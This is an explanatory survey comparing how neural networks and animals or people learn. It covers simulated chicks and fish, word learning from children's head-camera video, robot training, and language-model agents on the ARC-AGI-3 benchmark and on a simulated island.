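Similarity in how a network and a person reach decisions is better evidence that they work alike than similar scores, because many different methods can produce the same score. A method unlike a person's would also have to reproduce the person's response times, pattern of confidence and corrections in mid-reach. This evidence can still mislead. The choices and timing of the networks without recurrence resembled those of people, and only measurements of the networks' internal activity revealed that the mechanism was different.

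Accumulating evidence is also close to the best way to do this task, so any sufficiently good learner might arrive at it. The result supports the view that people and networks solve this problem alike, but does not imply that they are alike in other ways. The networks, however, responded much faster and more uniformly than people, because their simulated arms had no nerve delays or muscle noise. People began the task after ten practice trials, while the eye-movement networks needed about a million steps, or more than four and a half hours of moving dots, before they began to use more than one step of motion.

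### How leading robots now learn

The leading general-purpose robots of 2025 and 2026 mostly start with a network already trained on text and images from the web, rather than random weights. Engineers then train the network to output movements as well as words, so that a robot can act on an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys this design.

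Most of the data for further training comes from people. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while it records the camera images and movements. The model π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, and GR00T N1.7 from 20,000 hours of video filmed from a human point of view. *LA4VLA* (2026) notes that most such models learn from demonstrations that combine images, instructions and movements. According to *RDGen* (2026), results from the GEN-0 and GEN-1 models suggest that performance improves predictably with more data from physical interaction.

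Random weights still play a small part, because engineers often attach an untrained module for producing movements to the pretrained network. Kadam and Parsa explain that training the two together can damage what the pretrained network has learned, so some engineers stop the new module's corrections from reaching the pretrained network.

Researchers now usually apply reinforcement learning later, to improve a robot that can already do the task. The model π*0.6 learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from a person who steps in. A second network estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, much as the temporal-difference error does, and training favours the better actions. Kadam and Parsa report that this more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures on the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso.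 *RL Token* (2026) notes that practice on a real robot takes time and wears the machine, which is a strong reason to begin with a capable policy.

### Where people are still ahead

At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that robots are much worse at handling objects, and that even picking up a drink can is difficult for them. The most impressive demonstrations of useful work are of tasks that take a person a few minutes at most. People also do jobs that last for hours, keep track of what they have finished and learn new tasks as they work.

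Sources disagree about how good robot hands are. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* claims that the best ones match or surpass human dexterity. Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* accepts that some equal the human hand in one respect, such as the number of ways they can bend, but argues that none combines its flexibility, strength, sensitivity and reliability. The human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and the tiny sensors in robot fingertips do not yet survive heavy use. The second account is more convincing because ordinary work needs all four qualities at once.

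Software may be improving faster than robot hands. Hindustan Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI did not design for robots, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera. But a demonstration shows only that a robot can do something once. Second Thoughts observes that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. Kadam and Parsa describe evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

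## Networks given a newborn's experience

The people and the networks that played Frostbite came to the game with very different experience. A fairer comparison would give both learners the same experience from the start and then the same test. Researchers can do this with chicks but not with human babies, because chicks walk and feed themselves from the day they hatch and can grow up without a mother.

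Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a white chamber with screens on two opposite walls. The only objects a chick sees are on the screens. Its food is grain because a heap of grain, unlike an object, does not keep a fixed shape. The researchers then build a copy of the chamber, called a digital twin, in a video-game engine and train networks on what a chick could see there. Other groups have trained networks on recordings from cameras that children wore on their heads, which come from children's lives but give researchers far less control.

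### Chicks and simulated chicks in the same chamber

In its first days, a chick becomes attached to an object it sees, normally its mother, and stays close to it. This is called imprinting, and researchers can use it to test what a chick recognises by recording which screen it stands beside.

In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) used data from chicks that spent their first week with a single object, which rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. In the tests, one screen showed this object from one of 12 ranges of angles, 11 of them new to the chick. The other screen showed an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour, always from the angles at which the chick had seen the first object. On most trials, the unfamiliar object was therefore the closer match, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen, so a chick that merely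 compared images would have gone to the wrong screen.

The researchers then trained 312 simulated chicks in the digital twin. Each had a small convolutional network with its own random starting weights and learned by reinforcement learning for a million steps. The only reward came from one of three curiosity formulas, which gave more reward for novel input, and no chick was rewarded for approaching the object. One formula, for example, depended on how well the agent could predict its next view. After training, the researchers froze the weights because a chick also stops learning about its imprinted object after the first few days.

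Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, studied a different problem, separating an object from its background. For five days, 35 chicks saw one object turning in front of one background. Because the two always appeared together, a learner that relied only on which features occur together would treat them as one thing. The test then showed the object on new backgrounds. This time the agents' reward was the share of their view that the object filled, so an agent earned 0.25 when the object filled a quarter of its view.

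| Test | Chicks that passed | Agents that passed | Agents' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring the familiar object to a blank screen | all | 37% | curiosity |
| Recognising the object from new angles | 87% | 5% | curiosity |
| Approaching the familiar object | all | all of the basic type | size of the object in view |
| Recognising the object on new backgrounds | all | none | size of the object in view |

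The poor results with curiosity could reflect motivation as much as perception, since a curious agent has no obvious reason to prefer the thing it has seen most. Agents with one curiosity formula spent 67% of their time near the familiar object, while agents with another spent 50%, the chance level. The chicks averaged 88%. Garimella and colleagues' experiment largely removes this doubt, because their agents had a strong reason to approach the object and did approach it, but still failed on new backgrounds. They had learned the object and its background as a single pattern.

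Pak and colleagues also found that the chicks ended up much alike, while the agents varied widely. About a fifth of the agents consistently went to the unfamiliar object, which was the closer match in pixels, and most of the others showed no clear preference. All the agents had the same architecture and, within each condition, the same surroundings, but they differed in their curiosity formula, their random starting weights and the path each one happened to take. The agents lacked whatever brings different chicks to the same result, which might equally be innate knowledge of objects or a better general method of learning.

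### Networks that only watched

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) programmed a simulated agent to move around the virtual chamber and recorded up to 80,000 images from its point of view. They trained networks on these images alone, so the networks chose no actions and received no rewards or labels.

One of the training methods uses the time between images as its training signal. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar for images within about 300 milliseconds of each other and less similar for images further apart. The object in view rarely changes that quickly, so two neighbouring images probably show the same thing from slightly different angles, and the network learns to give less weight to differences caused by the angle.

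To score a network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to tell the two objects apart. They trained the classifier on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles and tested it on the twelfth, where guessing would score 50%. A small network scored 52.5% before training with the time method and 77.2% after. Vision transformers, which do not have convolution built in, matched or exceeded the chicks. Most of the networks trained this way also did well and badly at the same angles as the chicks.

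Even untrained networks did better than guessing. A convolutional network with 10 layers and random weights scored 60.1%, and one with 34 layers scored 76.1%, so the architecture, together with the linear formula, accounted for much of the score. The best training method raised the 10-layer network's score to 88.9% and the 34-layer network's to 80.3%.

The linear formula also learned from labelled images of both objects, which no chick receives, so Pandey and colleagues ran a test without labels. They trained an added part to redraw the familiar object from the network's numbers, then measured its error in redrawing each test image. The average error was lower for the familiar object than for the new one in the convolutional network and in three of the four transformers. This suggests that the networks had learned to recognise the object just by looking, although a difference between averages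 is weaker evidence than a chick's repeated choice of the correct screen.

Yet agents in the same chamber almost always failed, which is puzzling. Pak and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the agents remember, decide and act, because similar visual networks can learn the task. The amount of training may also matter. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick takes in about 3 million images in its first week, assuming that its brain learns from about ten images a second and that it sleeps half the time. At that rate, the 80,000 images amount to about four hours of a chick's life, including sleep, and an agent's million steps amount to little more than two days.

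### What movement contributes

Chicks also recognise objects by shape, even if they have only ever seen one object. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) studied what a network needs in order to learn this. They tested transformers on 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours. Transformers with random weights grouped the objects by colour. After training on images from a chamber with a single object, the three larger transformers grouped objects by shape, including objects they had never seen, but the smallest, with 5.8 million weights, did not.

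The researchers then removed parts of this experience. Putting the images in random order stopped the transformers from learning shape. Most transformers learned shape only partly when the simulated agent kept its head still, or when it jumped from place to place without seeing the views in between. A single object was enough because a moving observer sees it from thousands of connected viewpoints. Convolutional networks needed less variety and failed only when the images were out of order, so built-in structure can replace some experience.

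The transformers also depended on random changes that the researchers made to the images during training. In separate tests on video from adults, the networks learned shape only if these changes removed or distorted the colour. The human eye does something similar, because its colour receptors are densest at the centre of the retina, while receptors that respond only to brightness dominate elsewhere. When Pandey and colleagues replaced the artificial changes with a simulated retina that detected colour only in a small central area, the networks again learned shape, but with a large colour area they grouped by colour. In this account, evolution contributes the design of the eye and need not supply any knowledge of shapes.

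These results show that the images produced by movement are valuable, but they don't show the value of choosing how to move, because the researchers decided where the simulated agent went and the networks learned from its recordings. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, treat learning by observation and learning by action as two systems with opposite weaknesses. A learner that only observes can use huge amounts of data, but it cannot decide what to look at next and struggles to separate cause from coincidence. A learner that acts can test what causes what, but it usually needs many attempts. Dupoux and colleagues argue that children switch between the two as needed, while engineers usually make that choice for a network.

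### Artificial fish that form groups

Artificial agents have come closer to animals in their social behaviour. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, built a virtual copy of a laboratory zebrafish tank. Twenty artificial fish learned together in it from images and curiosity rewards, with no reward for staying close to one another. They moved at random at first and formed groups by the end of training. They also came to prefer members of their own group to outsiders.

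An earlier study of real zebrafish had described their grouping with a simple rule. Suppose a fish has *N₁* others on one side and *N₂* on the other, and spends a share *p* of its time responding to them. The probability that it turns to the first side is

p × N₁/(N₁ + N₂) + (1 − p)/2.

In young zebrafish, *p* rose from 0.01 at 6 days old to 0.47 at 24 days. With two fish on the left and one on the right, a 24-day-old fish should therefore turn left with a probability of 0.47 × 2/3 + 0.53/2, or about 0.58. The artificial fish largely followed the same rule, and their attraction to one another also grew with training. Unlike real fish, they kept others mostly in front of or behind them instead of alongside, probably because they had one forward-facing eye rather than one on each side.

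McGraw and colleagues had predicted this result. Other fish are usually the least predictable things in a tank, so an agent that seeks surprises will follow them. The experiment shows that grouping can arise without a built-in social drive. It does not show that real fish group out of curiosity, because an innate attraction to other fish could produce the same pattern. The researchers matched 20 stages of training to 20 days of a fish's life, so the comparison concerns the course of development and not its speed. Following a moving neighbour is probably visually easier than recognising an object from a new angle, which may be why these agents did so much better than the simulated chicks.

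### Words learned from a child's recordings

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, published in *Science* in 2024, is the best-known study with children's recordings. Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals, together with transcripts of what people said nearby. In a test of 22 words, the network chose the matching picture from four frames of the child's video about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It could also match some words to photographs of objects that were not in the video. The network learned only from the recordings and could not point, reach for anything or ask what something was.

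The training method, contrastive learning, teaches the network to give a frame and an utterance a higher matching score if they occurred together than if they did not. For example, an utterance containing "ball" might score 2, 1 and 0 with three frames, the first of which occurred with it. The method converts the scores into probabilities with the exponential function, which gives the correct frame a probability of e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.67. The error is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. Gradient descent reduces this error by raising the first score and lowering the others. Over many utterances, the network learns to match "ball" with what the frames with balls have in common. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning, and many had doubted that it could work in a real, cluttered home.

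The result came from one child, so Vong and Lake repeated the work with all three children in the same collection of about 400 hours of recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) describes how automatic transcription gave them about seven times as much usable data. The networks again learned to match words to objects, although their accuracy varied from one child's data to another's.

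*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger collection, 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The researchers trained the word-learning part of the system separately from the visual network, to compare different visual networks. With one already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet, the system chose the right photograph in 81.6% of trials covering 60 common objects. With visual networks trained from scratch on the children's video, it did far worse, though still clearly better than chance. Testing on frames from the children's own surroundings did not close the gap.

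This weakens the claim that a child's recordings alone are enough. The visual networks trained only on the children's video could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they had much more trouble linking a word to one object in a crowded, badly framed scene. Frank and colleagues conclude that good vision comes before this kind of word learning, and leave open whether a child learns to see well or partly inherits the ability.

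The network also learned differently from a child. It began to match words after relatively little data and then improved gradually. Children know few of these words at the age of one, when they have been awake for about 4,000 hours, more than the whole collection contains. In their second year they learn far faster than the network ever did. Matching words to scenes did not produce this acceleration in the network. Frank and colleagues suggest several possible causes in children, including better memory and attention and a growing ability to work out what other people mean.

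### Expectations about objects

Infants look longer at events that should be impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and psychologists take this as a sign of surprise. Researchers can test a network that predicts video in a similar way, by comparing its prediction error on possible and impossible versions of the same event. Garrido and colleagues did this in 2025 with networks that had learned to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos. The networks that predicted an abstract representation of the video, instead of its pixels, had larger errors when objects disappeared or changed shape. Even networks trained on about a week of video distinguished possible from impossible events better than chance. Learning to predict can therefore be enough to produce some of the expectations that infants have. But people had filmed and framed these videos, which did not record what a baby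 sees. The test also does not show that a network would use its expectations to act, for example by searching behind the screen.

Chicks do act on such expectations. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) reports experiments on 16 chicks from the same kind of chamber. The chicks expected things to still exist when out of sight, which is called object permanence, even when what they had seen contradicted it. A learner that only absorbed the regularities of its surroundings should have given up this expectation. But Pandey and colleagues' 2024 paper cites evidence that chicks develop object permanence only if they see objects move slowly and smoothly. Both findings could be true if experience triggers the expectation without determining its content.

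### What the recordings and the chambers leave out

A head camera records the result of choices the child has already made. The child turned towards a toy, picked it up and held it close, and an adult often named it at that moment. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* project finds that infants' views are fairly stable in the early months and contain more objects and actions as they learn to sit, reach and crawl. A network trained on the video benefits from the child's choices without learning to make them. The benefit is probably large. Frank and colleagues estimated that the words referred to something visible in only 10% of their pairs of frames and utterances, and training on those pairs alone raised the score from 81.6% to 88.8%. A child can also look again when unsure what a word meant, which the network cannot do.

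The recordings cover very little of a child's life, so a network that falls short on them might do better with everything a child experiences. If a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, the 61 hours in the *Science* study are about 1.5% of one year, and the 2,441 hours from 48 children equal about seven months of one child's waking time. Most of the larger collection was recorded inside the home, and many of the families have high incomes. None of the recordings include touch, effort or taste.

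The comparison also assumes that a newborn starts roughly where a random network does, which is false even for a chick. *Steps towards a computational ethology* describes chicks' unlearned preferences for face-like patterns and things that move like animals, which influence what they imprint on. The brain also develops before hatching or birth, partly through activity that the eyes generate on their own in the dark. A digital twin can reproduce the chamber from the chick's first day of sight, but not the brain that the chick has already developed by then.

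### Is general learning enough?

As Pandey, Wood and Wood point out, nativists and empiricists agree that genes give a brain some starting bias. Nativists think this bias includes content about particular subjects, such as objects, space and number, while empiricists think it is general and that experience supplies the content.

*Solving the origins of knowledge* makes the strong empiricist claim that a general learner that reduces its prediction errors over time will come to perceive stable objects simply because a newborn's experience contains them. In a conference abstract, Samantha Wood (2026), who works on the same experiments, gives evolution a larger role and attributes perceptual and cognitive abilities to the combination of general-purpose networks with specialised bodies. Her account fits the retina results better, since the same network learned shape with one eye and colour with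 another.

The empiricists have largely answered the old argument that a newborn sees too little to learn from. A few hours of simulated views of one object were enough for a network to recognise it from new angles. This shows that learning could produce the ability, but not that it does so in chicks. The successes also come from separate systems, each trained for one purpose. No single agent in these experiments started from random weights, learned from its own first-person view, chose its own movements and then recognised objects as reliably as a chick.

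That gap gives nativists only weak evidence for innate knowledge, because the agent may have lacked something else, such as a larger network, a better memory or more suitable drives. Chicks raised on evidence against object permanence still expect hidden objects to persist, which is stronger evidence because it comes from the animals themselves. The same experiment would be a good test for a network. If the network lost the expectation while the chicks kept it, a difference in experience could not explain the result.

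## Agents trained on human text before they act

The chicks learned from what they saw and did in one small chamber. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also start from random weights, but engineers first train them on a large share of the text that people have published. With access to tools, these models can operate computers, play unfamiliar games and occupy themselves for hours without a task. They behave more like people than any other system that started from random weights, but they were also trained on the most human-made material.

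### From predicting text to carrying out tasks

Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in human text. Suppose a passage reads "She turned the key and the door", and the next word is "opened". If the network gives "opened" a probability of 0.1, the error is −log 0.1, or about 2.3; at a probability of 0.6, the error is about 0.5. Gradient descent makes the actual next word more probable, and training repeats this over trillions of words.

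To predict text well, a network has to learn grammar, but also what keys do and what people try next when a door stays shut. DQN had no such knowledge when it started on Frostbite. But a network trained only to continue other people's text has not been trained on the results of its own actions. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer.

Engineers next train the model on examples of good responses, using the same prediction method. People then compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to give each response a score that fits their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is

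1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people would choose A about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher scores. This stage contributes less knowledge than a way of behaving. The model learns to follow instructions, keep to a role and stop when it has finished.

In the third stage, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as repairing software until it passes a set of tests. Suppose it makes eight attempts at one repair and two succeed. If each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, giving +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure, and uses the results to make the steps that led to success more likely. The model can learn this way to check its work,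 recover from errors and reason at length in writing before it acts.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that models that answered without written reasoning still did badly in March 2026 on its oldest set of grid puzzles. People solve each of these puzzles in about 30 seconds. Larger pretraining runs had not fixed this weakness in the models.

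A program called a harness connects the model to its surroundings. The harness sends the model an observation as text or an image, the model replies with a command, and the harness carries out the command and returns the result. The weights normally stay fixed during use, so the agent has to keep what it learns in its context, which is the material it receives with each request, or in files it can reread. AdA, the XLand agent, kept a similar record for a few minutes. A language agent can keep its record for days, but the context is limited in length, so the harness has to drop or summarise older material.

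### Conversation and choices

Turing's imitation game tests conversation, the skill language models are trained in most. Jones and Bergen ran the game twice, with separate groups of people (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). Each interrogator exchanged messages for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the person |
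|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told the same | 56% |
| ELIZA, a program from the 1960s with simple rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Interrogators identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27% of the time and took it for the human the other 73%. A perfect imitation would be taken for the human 50% of the time, so the interrogators had a mistaken idea of how people write in such chats, and GPT-4.5 fitted this idea better than real people did.

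The result is limited evidence of humanlike behaviour. ELIZA does little more than rephrase what the other person types, yet it fooled almost a quarter of the interrogators, so a five-minute conversation is a weak test. The two most successful models also had instructions to seem human. The interrogators only read messages, so they learned nothing about how the system would handle an unfamiliar object or a failed plan.

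Psychology experiments come closer to action because they record what people choose. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out each session as text. A session might describe two slot machines, then list which one the person played each time and what it paid. They then took Llama 3.1, which was already pretrained, and trained it further to predict the choices. The new model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It also predicted choices well with new cover stories and some changes to the tasks.

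Critics dispute that this makes Centaur a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without specifying any mechanism that produces it. It would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not, and that a loose resemblance between artificial networks and brains is not enough to distinguish them either.

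The moving-dots experiment supports the critics, since some of its networks chose much as people do but by a different mechanism. Centaur could also arrive at human choices by a method that no person uses. The criticism doesn't undermine the narrower result that human text and records of choices contain enough regularity for a network to predict much of what people do in an experiment. However, predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than acting sensibly in an unfamiliar environment.

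### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests that second ability. Each of its games shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, decide what the goal probably is and then reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help.

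The games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leave out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They are meant to require only very general knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. As in the disguised video games, neither people nor models get familiar clues, which removes some of the advantage that a model gets from reading about human culture.

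Every game has several levels. The first is easy and acts as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has already discovered. According to *Schema* (2026), the 25 public games contain 183 levels. Official scores for commercial models come from another 55 games, which the designers keep hidden. They made these games harder than the public ones and different in kind. A further 55 games are for a competition.

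The score counts actions, including those spent on exploring. If people need *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25%, not 50%. A run normally ends when the agent has used five times the human count, at which point solving the level would earn only 4%. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose an agent matches people on three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15, or about 47%.

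The human figure comes from members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and *h* is roughly the median number of actions, counting only those who completed the level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten finished each one, so an individual would score well below 100% on average. Participants saw each game only once, but they tried about nine games in a session and could get used to the format.

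This score counts only a model's moves, even if the model writes thousands of words before each one. That suits a comparison of how much experience each learner needs, but it doesn't measure how much computing the learner does with that experience.

### Scores from March to September 2026

The best model solved almost nothing when the test appeared in March 2026. Six months later another reached 99.9%.

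| Month | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | standard | hidden | 0.1% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | standard | hidden | 0.2% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | standard | hidden | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | hidden | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | hidden | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | public | 13.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | hidden | 30.2% |
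| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | hidden | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | hidden | 99.9% |

Only rows with the same harness and the same set of games allow a fair comparison between models. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Opus 5, but Sol earned its score on the easier public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the harnesses differed. On hidden games with the standard harness, the best score still rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists newer flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but now that one score has reached 99.9%, this test can barely distinguish them.

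### How the harness changes the result

Before each move, the standard harness gives every model the current screen and any notes the model has saved, but not its private reasoning from earlier moves. A person in this position would forget their thoughts after every move and have to rely on a notepad.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's poor result to this arrangement. One setting preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, condensed a long history instead of discarding it. With both enabled and its weights unchanged, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

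ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports similar tests with a harness called the Provider Adapter, which uses the memory features that a developer designed for its own model. Astra's scores on the hidden games depended far more on the harness than on how much the model reasoned before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
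| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than on the standard harness at maximum effort. Remembering the game so far seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. But the documented difference between the standard harness and the Provider Adapter is that the Provider Adapter lets the model remember its reasoning from earlier moves, as people do. The Provider Adapter is therefore the closer match to a human player, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing models. François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, accepted such general settings if they were not made for the benchmark and every customer could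 use them.

A harness that people build for these particular games can contain their own solutions to the games. The foundation tested one such harness, from Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6. The score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what has happened and uses it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% this way, again with their weights unchanged. But the researchers reported this score themselves, and it is for public games. They also reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result.

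Researchers also disagree about why the early scores were so low. The foundation concluded from the Duke result that models could perceive the screens well enough, because they could win when given the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. The Duke test doesn't settle the question, because its harness let the model run code on past screens, and that could have made up for poor perception as well as poor strategy.

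### Astra and the human players

With its own memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even after the models learned to win. DQN did badly at Frostbite even after weeks of play, while Astra worked out new games with less interaction than a typical successful player.

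Astra's methods were not especially humanlike. It kept notes in a compact algebra of its own, which recorded positions, the lengths of moving parts and the order of planned changes. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. The human players had no such tools. Computing for the hidden games cost $18,817 at the 99.9% setting, or about $340 a game, while the participants earned about $13 for each game they tried.

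Training on similar games could also have helped. ARC Prize suspects that models had trained on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right colour names for a puzzle that contained only numbers and didn't mention its source. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ from the public ones to make this harder, but no designer can be sure how much a game differs from everything in a model's training data. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize does not regard success at them as proof of general intelligence.

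### Thirty hours on an island

Every ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal, which the player has to find. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used an environment with no goal. They connected Claude Code, a coding assistant running the model Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on a simulated island. The island had hills and platforms, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent received positions and shapes as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects.

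Thirteen agents, all called Eko, each spent 30 hours alone on the island. Each session began with the word "Begin", and a program prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped. Every hour the island returned to its original state, and the agent lost its context but kept its files. One file held a log of events, and another held knowledge and techniques.

The agents climbed hills, built towers and laid out letters and patterns. One used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. After it threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial. Another drew a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list for shapes it had not yet made. A third claimed a record of 50 juggling cycles, found that the catches had been too quick to be real, withdrew the claim and tried again under stricter rules. Some agents rested, answering each prompt to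 continue with a single full stop.

Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with classic accounts of play and found four shared features. The agents made up their own rules, repeated activities with variations, pretended that objects were something else and pursued goals that served no further purpose. The researchers make no claim about whether the agents enjoyed it.

The agents had no assigned task, but they were still given direction. Each had a file saying that it was curious, got bored easily and loved exploring. Five further agents ran without that file, but a program kept prompting them to continue, as it did the others. A language model also identified the activities and rated how playful they were, so the ratings depend on how another system classifies play.

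### What the notes preserved

To test whether the agents had learned anything, Cloos and colleagues gave each one four tasks it had not been preparing for, with an hour for each. Thirteen new agents with the same weights but empty memory files took the same test.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
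| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | about the same | about the same |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent has to know that the rock produces new cubes when it lands hard, and almost all the experienced agents had learned this. When the researchers erased every mention of the technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks did not change. This is unusually direct evidence of what an agent has learned and where it keeps the knowledge. Researchers cannot run the same test on a person, because they cannot erase a single fact from someone's memory, and erasing one from a network's weights is difficult.

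Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, because the block keeps the jump's speed. The designers had not known that their simulator allowed this. One agent took one minute to land a block on the Spire with its notes on the technique, and 19 minutes without them.

The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that towers had to be built by throwing. It was among the worst tower builders, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the belief. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, lower than any newcomer's. Another agent never wrote down how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one, either in 30 hours or in the tests. Yet another decided that the ring flew far because of its aerodynamic shape, although the island has no air.

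A false note is hard to correct because an agent that relies on it is less likely to make the attempt that would disprove it. An agent that has noted that placing does not work will throw instead. After each hourly reset, it also has the note without the experience that led to it, so it cannot easily judge how good the evidence was. One agent did correct such a note when it retried placing the rock, which it had recorded as impossible, and succeeded. People hold on to false beliefs for similar reasons, but they usually have other people around who do things differently. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share what they have found, because different agents made different mistakes.

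### Copying and consequences

Bowling, basketball and memorials come from human culture, and the text used to train these agents describes them many times. The agents may therefore act like people only because they reproduce what people have recorded. The persona file is another reason to suspect this, since a model given a description of itself as curious may simply continue the story of a curious character.

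Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples cannot be the whole explanation, because the island was new and what the agents learned there improved their later results. This is convincing about the learning, since no training text could have revealed that this rock makes cubes, and the skill depended on a note the agent wrote after seeing it happen. The argument is weaker for the play, because an agent could discover how throwing works on the island and still go bowling only because people do. The researchers do not claim to know what produced the playful behaviour.

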